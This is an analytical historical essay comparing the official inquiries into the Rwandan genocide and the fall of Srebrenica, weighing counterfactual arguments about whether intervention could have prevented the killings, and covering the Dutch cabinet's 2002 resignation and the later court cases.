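Two parliaments had already investigated. *Parliamentary commission of inquiry regarding the events in Rwanda* (Mahoux and Verhofstadt, 1997) presented the Belgian Senate's findings, and *Rapport d'information* (Brana and Cazeneuve, 1998) presented those of the French National Assembly. In 2000 a panel appointed by the Organisation of African Unity (OAU), the predecessor of the African Union, published *Rwanda : Le Génocide qu'on aurait pu stopper* ("the genocide that could have been stopped"). Two reports on France's role followed in 2021, one from a commission led by the French historian Vincent Duclert for President Emmanuel Macron, and the other from an investigation led by the American lawyer Robert Muse for the Rwandan government.

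| Inquiry | Set up by | Evidence | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoux and Verhofstadt, 1997 | Belgian Senate | Hearings, including with victims' families, and Belgian diplomatic cables | Belgian politicians shared responsibility, and Dallaire showed poor judgement |
| Brana and Cazeneuve, 1998 | Two committees of the French National Assembly | Testimony and French documents | France underestimated extremism but was not involved in the genocide |
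| United Nations, 1999 | Annan, with the Security Council's support | All UN files and over 100 interviews, but no national papers | UN members lacked the will to act and gave the mission too few resources |
| OAU, 2000 | African governments | Interviews and existing research, without the means to investigate the plane crash | The Security Council could have stopped the genocide |
| Duclert, 2021 | President Macron | French state archives, including presidential papers | France bore "heavy and overwhelming" responsibilities but was not complicit |
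| Muse, 2021 | Rwandan government | Documents and witnesses, without French cooperation | France enabled a foreseeable genocide |

The inquiries differ partly because they asked different questions. The Belgian senators investigated their own government's actions and wanted to know who had failed to protect the ten soldiers it lost. *U.N. Could Have Hindered Rwanda Killing, Panel Says* (Los Angeles Times) described strong evidence before the panel that U.N. headquarters had thwarted its peacekeepers. *Belgian anger* (Maclean's, 1997) reported that the senators also denounced Dallaire for decisions that contributed to the deaths. They had not heard him in person because Annan refused to let him testify.

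Kupolati, also a general, thought that Dallaire had "acquitted himself well" with a flawed mandate and too few men. The Senate asked whether a commander had looked after particular soldiers on a particular morning, while Kupolati was judging Dallaire's conduct of the whole mission, so their judgements could both be fair. In 1996, a Belgian military court had acquitted Marchal, Dallaire's Belgian subordinate, over the deaths.

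The inquiries differ most on France. Paul Quilès, who chaired the French parliamentary mission, had been a minister under François Mitterrand, the president whose Rwanda policy it examined, and the mission lacked a full commission of inquiry's power to compel witnesses. It acknowledged serious errors, including France's failure to see what kind of regime it was supporting. In the Council debate of 2000, the French ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, stressed that other states and the Secretariat had used the available information no better than France.

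The UN inquiry could not settle the question of France's responsibility. It covered only October 1993 to July 1994, so it largely missed the years when France helped build up Habyarimana's army, and it left the broader policies of individual countries for others to examine. It reported that many witnesses credited the French operation of June 1994 with saving lives, but regretted that the troops had not joined UNAMIR. The OAU panel was far more critical, faulting France for supporting the regime and letting killers escape through the zone French troops controlled, and it called for reparations to Rwanda.

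The African organisation's panel blamed African leaders as well as outsiders. It asked for its report to go to the Security Council, saying the Council was central to its conclusions, and it condemned the silence of most African leaders during the genocide. The month the panel reported, African governments adopted a charter for the new African Union that allowed the union to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide. The panel deserves little credit for this, because the governments were already planning the union.

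The two reports of 2021 agree on many of the facts. Mitterrand and his advisers supported Habyarimana despite repeated warnings about massacres of Tutsi, and they saw the RPF as a foreign threat. Duclert's commission called this blindness and found nothing in the archives to show that French officials wanted to help commit genocide. Muse's team replied that Mitterrand and his advisers were not blind, because they knew of the danger and continued their support anyway. The team did not find that French officials or soldiers had taken part in the killing.

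They differ less than the word "complicity" suggests. Duclert's commission used it to mean willingness to join in the genocide. Someone who supplies a regime while knowing what it may do can be responsible without being willing to join in. The main remaining dispute is how much French leaders knew. The French diplomatic cable of October 1990 about the possible elimination of the Tutsi suggests that at least some of them had been told early.

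The sponsors' interests probably affected the tone and scope of the reports more than the facts in them. Macron wanted better relations with Rwanda, and an inquiry that found France gravely responsible but not complicit suited him. Rwanda's interests had also changed. In 2008, when the two countries had broken off relations, a Rwandan commission accused French officials and soldiers of direct participation in the genocide. In 2021, with relations improving, the report that the same Rwandan government commissioned from Muse did not repeat that charge.

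Not every inquiry protected its sponsor. The Belgian senators criticised Belgian ministers, the inquiry Annan commissioned criticised him, and Duclert's commission blamed the French state far more severely than the French parliament had. Access to records made a large difference. Duclert saw presidential papers, although the National Assembly refused him the files of its own 1998 mission.

### Apologies and accountability

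Apologies were more common than penalties. President Clinton told survivors at Kigali airport in March 1998 that the international community had been too slow to act and to call the crimes genocide. He did not mention that his officials had argued for withdrawing UNAMIR.

The UN inquiry asked for a clear apology from the UN and the governments concerned. On the day it reported, Annan accepted all its findings, including its criticism of Secretariat staff, and acknowledged that he had been one of those staff. He expressed "deep remorse" on behalf of the organisation, according to the United Nations' *Kofi Annan Emphasizes Commitment to Enabling UN Never Again to Fail* (1999). He won a second term in 2001, and Riza remained his chief of staff.

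The Belgian Senate's *Compte rendu analytique* (1997) records that the Senate debated its report in December 1997 with Prime Minister Jean-Luc Dehaene present. According to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, its members then questioned him about the political responsibilities the report had identified. Dehaene stayed in office until 1999, when he was succeeded by Guy Verhofstadt, one of the two senators who had presented the report. Verhofstadt had spent months on the evidence and had not been in government in 1994. He made the plainest of the apologies in April 2000, when he went to Kigali and asked for forgiveness in his country's name.

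France took longer to acknowledge responsibility. President Nicolas Sarkozy spoke of errors and a form of blindness in 2010. In 2021, two months after Duclert reported, Macron acknowledged France's responsibilities in a speech in Kigali and said that only survivors could grant forgiveness, but he did not formally apologise. In April 2024 his office announced that he would say France and its allies could have stopped the genocide but had lacked the will, but in the message he recorded, he stood by what he had said in 2021.

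Courts have convicted many of the Rwandans who organised and carried out the genocide, but claims against outsiders have fared badly. Survivors of the massacre at the ETO school and relatives of the dead sued the Belgian state and Belgian officers in Brussels. Munyaneza reports in *Belgian senator weighs in on Brussels ETO Kicukiro massacre case* that Alain Destexhe, the senator who had initiated the 1997 commission, called the case "exceptional" while it was under way. A lower court held in 2010 that Belgium, not the UN, had decided to withdraw the peacekeepers from the school. An appeal court reversed this in 2018, holding that the peacekeepers had been acting for the UN. The UN has immunity from national courts, so the ruling left the survivors with nobody to sue.

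French judges have also ended a long case about soldiers whom survivors accused of abandoning Tutsi at Bisesero, in western Rwanda, in June 1994, and an appeal court upheld that decision in December 2024. In August 2025 investigating judges in Paris dropped the case against Agathe Habyarimana, the president's widow, whom France had flown out of Kigali in the first days of the killing. They found too little evidence that she had been an accomplice to the genocide.

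## Could a response to the warnings have prevented the genocide in Rwanda?

Dallaire said in 1994 that with more troops and the right mandate he could have prevented most of the killing. The OAU panel later said much the same of the Security Council. These are counterfactual claims, about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Nobody can check such claims directly, but some have much better support than others.

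George and Holl proposed several tests for a claimed missed opportunity. Someone should have known of the alternative at the time, not only in hindsight. The action should lead to the supposed result in few steps, because each step might fail. If success depends on four steps that each have an 80 per cent chance of working, the chance that all four work is only about 41 per cent. The claim is also stronger if there was a turning point when events might have gone either way and one action could have settled them.

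### Raiding the arms caches

Dallaire proposed his raid in January 1994, before the genocide began, so the case for it does not rely on hindsight. It is harder to show that seizing some rifles would have prevented the murder of half a million people.

In 2000 the American political scientist Alan Kuperman challenged the common view that the UN could easily have stopped the genocide. The informant had offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons, which Kuperman compares with the 20,000 rifles and 500,000 machetes that the Rwandan government had imported over the previous two years. The cache amounted to less than 1 per cent of the number of rifles. UNAMIR might have found other caches, but only its first raid could have surprised the militia.

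Kuperman also notes that by mid-March the peacekeepers had recovered only 16 weapons and 100 grenades, although he says New York had authorised raids in early February. He overstates what New York allowed. Rwandan gendarmes had to do the searching, and news of the searches leaked, so the small haul is weak evidence of what Belgian troops would have found if they had arrived unannounced on 12 January. UNAMIR did better with shipments it could intercept itself. According to Feil's *Preventing Genocide* (1998), it stopped four planeloads of arms for the Rwandan army in January and February and put them under joint UN and government control.

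Most of the victims were killed with machetes, clubs or other simple weapons. Dobbs writes that the militia used such weapons in the vast majority of its murders at roadblocks, even though it had received automatic rifles earlier in the year. Seizing every hidden rifle in Kigali would have left the killers with the tools they mostly used, which farmers already had at home.

A small number of firearms made many of the largest massacres possible. In Kuperman's account, most Tutsi fled to churches, schools and stadiums in the first days, where they could often hold off crowds armed with clubs and machetes by throwing stones. In most of the country this lasted until about 13 April, when soldiers, reservists and police began to arrive with rifles and grenades. They fired into the crowded buildings, and the militia then went in to kill the survivors by hand. These firearms were mostly the army's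 and the police's own weapons, which UNAMIR had no prospect of seizing.

A raid might still have worked politically, by convincing the extremists that the UN would use force. It might equally have backfired, because UNAMIR was in Rwanda with the government's consent and the government could have expelled it. The militia could also have retaliated against the peacekeepers, who were scattered and still had no armoured personnel carriers. Dallaire had other reasons to want the raid, but it is a weak example of a missed opportunity to prevent the genocide.

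### A stronger force in February

Reinforcing UNAMIR before the killing began would more plausibly have prevented the genocide. Kuperman, who rejects most claims that outsiders could have prevented it, thinks this is the only proposal that had a good chance. Governments also knew of the option at the time, because Belgium was asking for a stronger mission until the United States and Britain blocked the idea.

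He estimates that the mission would have needed about 3,500 more well-trained troops in Kigali, with armoured vehicles, helicopters and proper supplies, and permission to seize weapons without consulting the Rwandan police. That would have put about 5,000 soldiers in the capital, or 16 for every thousand residents, a ratio that has been enough to control severe disorder elsewhere. He thinks the Rwandan government would probably have agreed, because it had asked the UN to dismantle armed groups, and opposition politicians who had negotiated the Arusha Accords still dominated its cabinet.

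The first two days of the genocide were close to a turning point. A few elite units in Kigali killed the prime minister and many other opposition politicians, which allowed the extremists to form their own government. A stronger peacekeeping force might have protected some of those politicians or arrested some of the killers.

But Noterdaeme reported the American and British refusal on 28 February, only 37 days before attackers shot down the president's plane. UNAMIR did not reach its full strength of 2,539 until 22 March, more than five months after the Council created it, and according to Feil it had no stocks of food, water, fuel or ammunition. A favourable vote at the end of February would have changed little by 6 April unless a government had sent a brigade that was ready to leave. A decision in December or January would have had a much better chance.

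The extra 3,500 soldiers would also have needed different orders, or they would not have fought. Feil writes that in April most governments, with the notable exception of Ghana's, told their contingents to protect themselves at all costs.

Kuperman thinks there was another option. Foreign governments had pressed Habyarimana to share power, which frightened the extremists, but had not sent a force that could restrain them. He argues that governments unwilling to send such a force should not try to make rulers give up power overnight. The effect of following this advice in Rwanda is harder to judge, because the civil war might have resumed without the pressure.

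### Five thousand troops in April

Scott Feil, an American army colonel, wrote the best-known case for intervention after 6 April. His study came out of a conference at Georgetown University in January 1997, where Dallaire presented a plan to a panel of senior officers from several countries. Feil concluded that 5,000 troops, mostly from one country and sent between 7 and 21 April, could have "significantly altered the outcome of the conflict". He thought they could have stemmed the violence in the capital and kept it from spreading to the countryside. The panel generally agreed that after the last week of April an intervention would have needed massive force.

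The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The Security Council would have given the force a Chapter VII mandate, with permission to use deadly force to stop the killing.
- The United States would have taken part, since few other countries could move and supply such a force.
- The troops would have been well trained, and would have had helicopters and good communications.
- They would have met only occasional resistance from small units of the Rwandan army or the RPF.

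Some evidence supports the last assumption. Neither side opposed the troops who came to evacuate foreigners in April, nor the French operation in June. But both forces had limited purposes, and neither tried to disarm the Presidential Guard or halt the RPF.

In Dallaire's plan, two battalions would fly into Kigali, secure it and silence the extremist radio stations. A third would drive in from Uganda and move down the east of the country. Two more would then take the north-west and west, and the force would spread into the south. Dallaire expected the RPF to stop fighting once the mass killing ended, since it would have no reason to continue.

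Some of the panel disagreed. They doubted that soldiers could tell genocidal violence from civil war, and thought that a force acting only against the genocide would seem to be helping the RPF, because most of the killing was behind government lines. They also saw no reason for the RPF to stop, since it was winning. They wanted to send all the troops at once and have them halt all violence, including the RPF's advance.

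This plan was more even-handed, but the RPF's advance ended the genocide in most of Rwanda. If foreign troops had stopped that advance and then been slow to reach the countryside, Tutsi there might have been worse off than if no troops had come.

Feil relied on the judgement of experienced officers. His study does not estimate how many lives the force would have saved, or compare its arrival with a detailed record of when people died in each part of the country.

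### The speed of the killing

Kuperman found from survivors' testimony that by 21 April, the last day of Feil's two-week window, the killers had destroyed most of the places where Tutsi had gathered. He estimated that perhaps 250,000 people, about half of the eventual total, were dead by then. The killing had also begun in most of the country on 7 April, so there was little time to stop it spreading from the capital.

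He estimated that a force large enough for the whole country would have weighed about 26,550 tons with its equipment. At an optimistic 800 tons a day, the airlift would have taken 33 days, or about 40 with preparation and unloading, though part of the force could have started work earlier. He then compared three possible American operations, assuming that President Clinton could not have known about a nationwide genocide before about 20 April.

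| Operation | Ground troops | End of large-scale killing | Extra Tutsi saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the war and the killing everywhere | about 15,000 | 15–25 May | about 125,000 |
| Occupy the south and west, away from the fighting | about 6,000 | 11 May in that area | about 100,000 |
| Patrol from the air or threaten bombing | none | uncertain | about 75,000 |

The smaller ground operation would have saved nearly as many people as the largest because the troops would not have had to stop the civil war first. The estimates are rough. They assume 650,000 Tutsi before the genocide and 150,000 survivors, both lower than McDoom's figures, and the last estimate assumes that air power would have prevented half of the later deaths.

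### Replies to Kuperman

Much of the criticism concerned the 20 April date. Des Forges (2000), in *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda*, replied that American officials knew within two days, not two weeks, that extremists with an openly genocidal agenda had murdered Rwanda's legitimate authorities. Another critic conceded that human rights groups had been slow to use the word "genocide", but thought there was ample precedent to expect massive killing. A third argued that Western governments had plenty of information but believed it only when it came from Western sources.

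Kuperman's evidence is strong on the question of when officials could have been sure that a nationwide genocide was under way. For the first two weeks, newspapers mostly described a civil war centred on Kigali, and on 18 April the *New York Times* was still reporting 20,000 deaths, about a tenth of the true number. But officials did not need that certainty to reinforce UNAMIR. Dallaire asked for 5,000 more troops on 10 April because of what he could see in the capital.

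An earlier order to intervene would have raised Kuperman's estimate of 125,000 lives saved, though not as much as some of his critics suggest. He calculates that reinforcements ordered on 10 April could not have begun major operations much before 20 April. About half of the eventual victims were still alive then, so a fast and successful force might have saved considerably more than 125,000 people, but it could not have prevented the genocide. Granting Dallaire's request would not necessarily have saved that many, because he did not yet know about the massacres outside Kigali and so had no reason to send troops there.

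They also disagree about how the killers would have reacted. Kuperman thinks the announcement of an intervention would have sped up the killing, as the approach of the RPF did, because the organisers were already guilty and would have wanted to eliminate witnesses. One officer on Feil's panel, who had been in Rwanda in 1994, thought the genocide began in earnest only when the extremists saw that the world would not act.

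Kuperman's own research gives the officer some support. He found that the extremists avoided large massacres where foreigners were watching, even if they were only Red Cross workers or priests. They took people away in small groups instead, and most of the Tutsi at these places were still alive at the end of April. Foreign observers could slow the killing without defeating anyone, and UNAMIR was already there, so this required no airlift. The effect might have disappeared if the extremists had decided that intervention was coming anyway. Still, keeping UNAMIR's troops at the sites they guarded, and adding more sites, would probably have been the quickest way to save lives in April.

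Some of the troops sent to evacuate foreigners might have helped. About 1,000 had reached Kigali by 10 April, and another 1,100 were less than two hours away by air. Kuperman doubts that they could have restored order, because half would have had to guard the airport and assembly points, and they faced several thousand Rwandan soldiers and militiamen, as well as RPF troops who had threatened to attack if the evacuation force stayed longer. His argument against sending them to fight is convincing, but his argument against leaving them to guard people is less so.

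Of Feil's requirements, American participation was the least likely to be met. According to The Atlantic (2001), officials ruled out sending American troops early on and had a narrow idea of what was possible. Human Rights Watch's *International Responsibility* is harsher and accuses the United States of putting saving money ahead of saving lives. This reluctance did not make intervention impossible by George and Holl's tests, since the government could have chosen otherwise. But anyone predicting in January what Washington would do would have had to take it into account.

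### Was the genocide planned long in advance?

Historians and lawyers still disagree about when the organisers decided to exterminate the Tutsi. This disagreement does not concern whether there was a genocide, because people can form an intent to destroy a group over years or in days.

Feil calls the killing planned and systematic, and cites the militia's training, the lists of victims and the roadblocks that went up at once. Others add the imported machetes, the hate broadcasts and a 1992 army paper that defined the enemy to include Tutsi. Kuperman also believes there was a plan, but doubts that 5,000 troops could have stopped the genocide.

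The tribunal's judgment on Colonel Bagosora in December 2008 was more cautious. The judges convicted him of genocide but acquitted him of conspiring to commit it before 7 April 1994. A criminal court can convict on indirect evidence only if no other reasonable explanation fits, and the militia's weapons and training might have been for another war with the RPF. The judges therefore found an earlier conspiracy unproven but did not rule it out. Genocide deniers sometimes cite the acquittal but leave out the conviction.

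Scott Straus, an American political scientist who interviewed convicted killers in Rwandan prisons, argues that the decision to commit genocide came late. In his account, hardliners had prepared for violence but escalated to extermination after the president's assassination, when they were losing the war and trying to keep power. A former member of the American embassy in Kigali, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2019), also describes genocide as a choice made by the extremists who took over after the assassination. The embassy had warned of massive political violence, based more on intuition than hard data, but had not foreseen its scale.

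Events in the provinces fit this account fairly well. There was little killing in Butare, in the south, until the authorities removed its Tutsi prefect on 18 April, and large-scale killing in Gitarama began only around 21 April, after government forces arrived. If everyone had been waiting for a signal, the killing should have started in these places at the same time as elsewhere. But the delays could also mean that local officials were resisting an existing plan. The most plausible account may be a combination in which extremists had prepared to murder their opponents and massacre Tutsi, then decided on nationwide extermination in the days after 6 April.

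### What a warning could have stated

If a plan to exterminate the Tutsi existed by January, somebody could in principle have discovered it and given a warning that named the planners and their aim. If the organisers decided in April, no informant could have reported the decision in January. In that case, the most anyone could accurately have warned was that these people had weapons, had organised massacres before and might kill on a far larger scale if they were about to lose power.

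A conditional warning is less alarming, and officials who want proof of a plan can easily dismiss it. But it would have been just as good a reason to strengthen UNAMIR, and perhaps a better one, because outsiders are more likely to deter people who are still undecided.

If the decision to commit genocide came late, the most important warnings also came late, in April, when the killing had begun in some places but not in others. The authorities removed Butare's prefect three days before the Security Council voted to cut UNAMIR.

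## What did the Srebrenica inquiries conclude, and why did the Dutch government resign?

The Security Council gave a small force a narrow task in Rwanda, but in Bosnia it made large promises without supplying the troops to keep them. The official inquiries into the fall of Srebrenica differed in their judgments of the soldiers and their superiors, but they traced much of the failure to decisions that governments made in 1993.

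### The creation of the safe areas

In early April 1993 Sadako Ogata, the UN High Commissioner for Refugees, wrote that the people trapped in Srebrenica expected to die if they stayed. She saw two options. The UN could send more troops and aid and turn the enclave into a protected area, or it could organise a large-scale evacuation. The Bosnian government opposed evacuation because it thought removing the women and children would make a Serb attack easier. On 16 April, after one delegation reported that the town had already fallen, the Security Council declared it a safe area.

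The Council made demands but gave UNPROFOR no means to enforce them. The Secretariat told the force's commander that the resolution created no military duty to protect the town. UNPROFOR therefore negotiated a ceasefire under which Srebrenica's defenders would give up their weapons. About 170 UNPROFOR soldiers, mostly Canadians, entered the town. The defenders handed over some 300 weapons, many of them unserviceable, and moved others out of town.

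In May the Council extended the policy to Sarajevo and four other towns, with 50 extra unarmed observers. On 4 June, in Resolution 836, it told UNPROFOR to "deter attacks" on the safe areas. The resolution's sponsors, France, Russia, Spain, Britain and the United States, left out the words "protect" and "defend" and linked the use of force to self-defence. The Russian representative nevertheless told the Council that UN forces would now stop any attack by all necessary means.

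UNPROFOR's commander estimated that deterrence would take about 34,000 more troops. The Council approved a "light option" of 7,600, which relied on the threat of air strikes to make up for the missing soldiers. None of the five sponsors initially offered any troops, although France and Britain later sent some. Several Muslim countries offered large contingents, but the Secretariat doubted that the Bosnian Serbs would let them deploy. Boutros-Ghali told the Council that Srebrenica itself needed no reinforcement under the light option, and officials cited the enclave as a success.

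Many people had warned that the safe area policy would fail. David Owen, a mediator in the war, called the proposals "flawed in concept" in November 1992. UNPROFOR's commander objected that "one cannot make war and peace at the same time". Venezuela's representative abstained on Resolution 836 and predicted that the safe areas would not be safe.

These warnings were unlikely to be heeded because the alternatives were fighting the Serbs or exempting Bosnia from the UN arms embargo, and the Council could not agree on either. Jenonne Walker, a White House official at the time, recalled in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015) that her colleagues thought it foolish to call a place safe without intending to keep it safe. She added that they had no credibility because the United States would not send troops.

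### Why the Netherlands volunteered

The Dutch were much keener than most of their allies. A committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, later examined why. Its report, *Enquête Srebrenica*, concluded that politicians had mainly humanitarian motives, strengthened by extensive press coverage of the war. The government also wanted to contribute actively to the international legal order, an aim written into the Dutch constitution.

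In March 1993 the MP Jaap de Hoop Scheffer publicly suggested using the Airmobile Brigade, a new unit of professional soldiers, for peace operations. In May parliament passed a motion asking the government to prepare the brigade for UN missions. The government had similar ideas, so neither it nor parliament acted as a check on the other.

Arie van der Vlis, the chief of the defence staff, and Hans Couzy, the commander of the army, thought the safe areas were unworkable because there was no peace settlement and no credible force. They also doubted that troops could deter an attack just by being there. But their main complaint was that the mission did not suit the brigade, which would have to use armoured vehicles. Other senior officers saw a chance to show the brigade off. The committee thought politicians were right to disregard the complaint about the brigade, but should have paid more attention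 to the doubts about whether the mission could work. Those doubts probably carried less weight because the same men had also made the weaker complaint about the brigade.

The defence minister, Relus ter Beek, offered a battalion on condition that the warring parties first reached a peace settlement. The foreign ministry removed the condition and told senior defence officials, and the offer went to the UN on 7 September 1993. Ter Beek said he learned of the change only years later.

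At this stage nobody had decided where the battalion would go. That month Sweden refused to let a Nordic battalion replace the Canadians in Srebrenica, and the Dutch eventually took over. When Ter Beek asked how dangerous the mission would be, his military advisers called the risks acceptable but could not say what that meant. Nobody drew up a structured risk analysis.

### The Secretary-General's report

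In November 1998 the UN General Assembly asked for a full account of what had happened at Srebrenica. Annan published it on 15 November 1999, a month before the Carlsson inquiry reported on Rwanda. He had chosen outsiders to investigate Rwanda, but the Secretariat investigated Srebrenica itself, and Annan had run UN peacekeeping for much of the period. His staff used classified UN files and interviewed diplomats, officers from both sides, former Dutchbat soldiers and survivors. They could not find out what intelligence governments had before the attack.

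The United Nations report nevertheless criticizes the Secretariat severely, especially over air power. Annan wrote that he, Boutros-Ghali and their colleagues had been deeply reluctant to use it because they feared that the UN would become a party to the war, that they would lose control of events, that aid deliveries would stop, and that the Serbs would retaliate against peacekeepers. The last fear was reasonable, since the Serbs had taken hundreds of peacekeepers hostage in May 1995. But air power was all that UNPROFOR had against a serious attack, and officials had weakened the threat by repeatedly saying in public that they did not want to use it.

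The Secretariat also misinformed the Security Council. The day before Srebrenica fell, it reported that the Serbs were not attacking when they were, blamed the town's defenders for Serb fire on a UN position, and did not mention urgent requests for air support. Annan doubted that accurate reports would have changed much, because many members had their own sources.

Annan was more lenient towards Dutchbat, which had about 150 fighting men with light weapons against 2,000 Serbs with armour and artillery. The Dutch never fired directly at the attackers. Annan thought resistance might have changed events but might also have led the Serbs to shell the refugees. He found it harder to explain why the Dutch did not fully report the ominous signs they saw after the town fell.

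He rejected the claim that the defenders had provoked the offensive by raiding Serb territory. In their biggest raid, they apparently killed up to four Serbs and captured about 100 sheep. He also found no evidence that anyone had secretly agreed to give up the town.

Annan traced many of the errors to an attempt to follow the rules of peacekeeping "when there was no peace to keep". Peacekeepers depend on consent and impartiality, so UNPROFOR worked closely with the Serbs, who held most of the land, and came into conflict with people who needed it to use force to keep them safe. Some officials also assumed that both sides were equally to blame. Annan wrote of an "institutional ideology of impartiality", and judged that negotiations with the Serb leaders had at times amounted to appeasement.

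Annan concluded that the world must meet a systematic attempt to expel or murder a people "decisively with all necessary means", and that the UN must never again send peacekeepers where there is no ceasefire or peace agreement. These two lessons are compatible only if some government is willing to fight. Otherwise, following the second would mean sending nobody, yet Annan thought that some Bosnians were alive only because UNPROFOR had been there.

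### The French mission

The French National Assembly set up its own mission after a campaign by Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity whose staff had worked in the enclave. Much of the interest was in General Bernard Janvier, the French officer who commanded all UN forces in the former Yugoslavia in July 1995. Some people suspected he had promised Mladić there would be no air strikes in return for the hostages' release.

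The mission heard Janvier, other officers and former ministers, and reported in November 2001. It found no proof of such a bargain but concluded that Janvier had misjudged the situation and that France shared responsibility for a general unwillingness to defend the enclave. Like the French mission on Rwanda, it lacked a full commission's power to compel witnesses, so its failure to find proof is weaker evidence that no bargain existed.

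Focusing on Janvier may also have obscured decisions by his superiors. In 2015 a television documentary reported that the American, French and British governments had agreed in late May 1995 to suspend air strikes. According to The Irish Times' *Dutch still furious with 'great powers' about Srebrenica*, President Clinton's former national security adviser, Sandy Berger, confirmed the agreement. The Dutch prime minister and defence minister of 1995 both said nobody had told them.

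### The NIOD report

The Dutch government commissioned NIOD in 1996, with parliament's agreement, to establish what had happened and how it could have happened. Its historians worked for more than five years and published their report on 10 April 2002, along with separate studies of intelligence, press coverage and other subjects.

NIOD held the Dutch government, the army and the UN all responsible, according to DW's *Mission Failed* (2002). It strongly criticised the government for sending poorly prepared troops to a volatile area without proper planning. It attributed the deployment to humanitarian concern and a wish for the Netherlands to play a significant international role.

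Some survivors denounced NIOD for finding no evidence that Slobodan Milošević, then president of Serbia, had ordered the killings, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Dutch government resigns over report on Serb massacre*. Jan Pronk, one of the ministers the report covered, also disagreed with it on several points. Other historians could not easily check NIOD's work because it kept the source material closed to researchers until at least 2022.

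### The resignation of April 2002

Joris Voorhoeve, the defence minister in 1995, had considered resigning immediately after the town fell. He stayed because he expected the foreign press to take his departure as an admission that Dutch troops had been negligent. Frits Bolkestein, his party's leader, later told him that resigning would have been wrong in principle, because UNPROFOR was the UN's responsibility.

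Pronk, the minister for development cooperation in 1995 and for the environment in 2002, spoke out first. Shortly before Easter 2002, the cabinet agreed not to comment until NIOD had reported, but Pronk was in the United States and missed the meeting. He had already recorded a television interview in which he said that Dutch politicians had failed. He offered to resign for speaking out of turn, but Prime Minister Wim Kok refused. Some of Pronk's colleagues questioned whether they could still trust him.

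The cabinet held a tense meeting on the Friday after NIOD published its report. By the following Tuesday, 16 April, Pronk and the defence minister, Frank de Grave, had said they might resign, according to The Independent's *Dutch cabinet resigns over Srebrenica massacre*. De Grave had taken office three years after the massacre but felt responsible on his department's behalf. Kok had spent the weekend considering whether he could decently carry on. He resigned that Tuesday, and the whole cabinet followed.

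Kok said the Netherlands took "partial political responsibility for the circumstances" of the murders, but no blame for the murders themselves. He added that the international community was anonymous and could not take responsibility towards the victims and survivors, whereas he could. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Dutch government falls after Bosnia report* quotes both statements.

He had been deputy prime minister when the Netherlands offered the battalion, and he later told the parliamentary committee that he shared the blame for gaps in the decision-making, and perhaps for too much naivety. But he could not see what the government could have done differently to prevent the disaster, and he rejected Pronk's claim that Dutch politics had failed.

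The government's resignation had little practical effect because an election was already due on 15 May, Kok was not standing again, and his ministers stayed on as caretakers. General Ad van Baal, the head of the army, who had been its second-highest officer at the time of the massacre, resigned the next day, according to RFE/RL (2002). Parliament then voted for an inquiry, but Kok said this had already been likely.

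Supporters saw the resignation as a rare case of a leader accepting responsibility for his country. Peter Cluskey, writing in the *Irish Times*, thought Kok was almost the only person who came out of the affair well. Survivors were less impressed. Hasan Nuhanović, who had worked as a UN interpreter in Srebrenica and lost his parents and brother, said the ministers' resignations were not justice and that he wanted justice done in court. Sabaheta Fejzić, whose son was taken away, said the ministers should have resigned long before.

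Kok was also criticized in the Netherlands for taking responsibility before answering for his decisions. He replied that parliament needed months to study the report, and that by then he would have left office and could not have resigned.

The resignation was mostly symbolic. It deprived the cabinet of full power for a few weeks and did nothing for the victims' families. But Kok could have let his term run out, and none of the governments that had voted for the safe areas in the Security Council resigned over them.

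### The parliamentary inquiry

Parliament appointed its committee in June 2002 so that it could reach a final political judgement on ministers, officials, officers and its own conduct. The committee initially had one member from each of seven parties. It studied documents, held public hearings and finished in January 2003.

The inquiries concluded that in 1993 the Dutch parliament and government gave too much weight to humanitarian concern and too little to whether the mission was feasible. They held both equally responsible. The reluctance of the larger powers to contribute troops should have made both reconsider.

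The committee also criticised the lack of intelligence. UNPROFOR collected little, partly because the UN feared losing its reputation for impartiality. The Netherlands had little intelligence of its own to trade with its allies, and some documents circulating at UNPROFOR's headquarters in Sarajevo were marked "not for Dutch eyes". The CIA had offered intelligence-gathering equipment for use in the enclave, but Couzy feared that local fighters would discover it. The committee thought he should have let the minister decide. It thought better intelligence would have left Dutchbat better prepared, but did not claim it would have saved the enclave.

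The members declined in principle to discuss what would have happened if people had acted differently, because nobody could know with enough certainty. This kept them from judging with hindsight, but it left readers with a long list of mistakes and little idea which mattered most. They also made no recommendations about future missions. A committee in 2000 had already proposed many, and parliament and the government had adopted nearly all of them.

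### The courts

The judges who heard the survivors' claims could not avoid counterfactual questions, because a defendant normally owes compensation only for harm that it caused.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Mladić and the Bosnian Serb political leader, Radovan Karadžić, of genocide at Srebrenica and sentenced both to life in prison. Relatives of the victims also sued the Netherlands and the UN in 2007, according to *Top court* (2019). Dutch courts ruled that the UN had immunity, so the relatives had to show that the Dutch state was responsible for Dutchbat's conduct, as the survivors of the ETO school in Kigali tried to do with Belgium.

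They first succeeded in a separate case over three men whom Dutchbat had made to leave its compound. Two were Nuhanović's father and brother, and the third was Rizo Mustafić, an electrician for the battalion. The Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable in 2013. In Amnesty International's *Netherlands*, Jezerca Tigani said this was the first time a government had been held to account for its peacekeepers' conduct under a UN mandate.

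The larger case, which the association Mothers of Srebrenica brought, ended on 19 July 2019. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case* (2019) explains how the judges reasoned:

- Dutchbat was acting for the UN until the evacuation of the refugees began on 12 July 1995, so the state was not liable for the fall of the town.
- The UN and the Dutch government decided together to evacuate the refugees and the battalion. From then on the state had effective control over Dutchbat and was answerable for what it did.
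- By the evening of 12 July Dutchbat knew that the men whom the Serbs were separating from their families faced a real risk of abuse and execution. It still guided refugees from outside the compound to the evacuation buses the next morning. The judges did not consider this wrongful, because the Serbs would have taken the men anyway and the guidance kept women and children from being trampled.
- Late on 13 July some 5,000 refugees remained inside the compound. Among them were about 350 men whom the Serbs had not seen. Dutchbat could have let these men stay but did not offer them the choice, and this was wrongful.

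The relatives only had to show that Dutchbat had deprived the 350 men of a real chance of survival, not that the men would have survived in the compound. Courts sometimes use the same approach in medical cases, when a late diagnosis has reduced a patient's chance of recovery.

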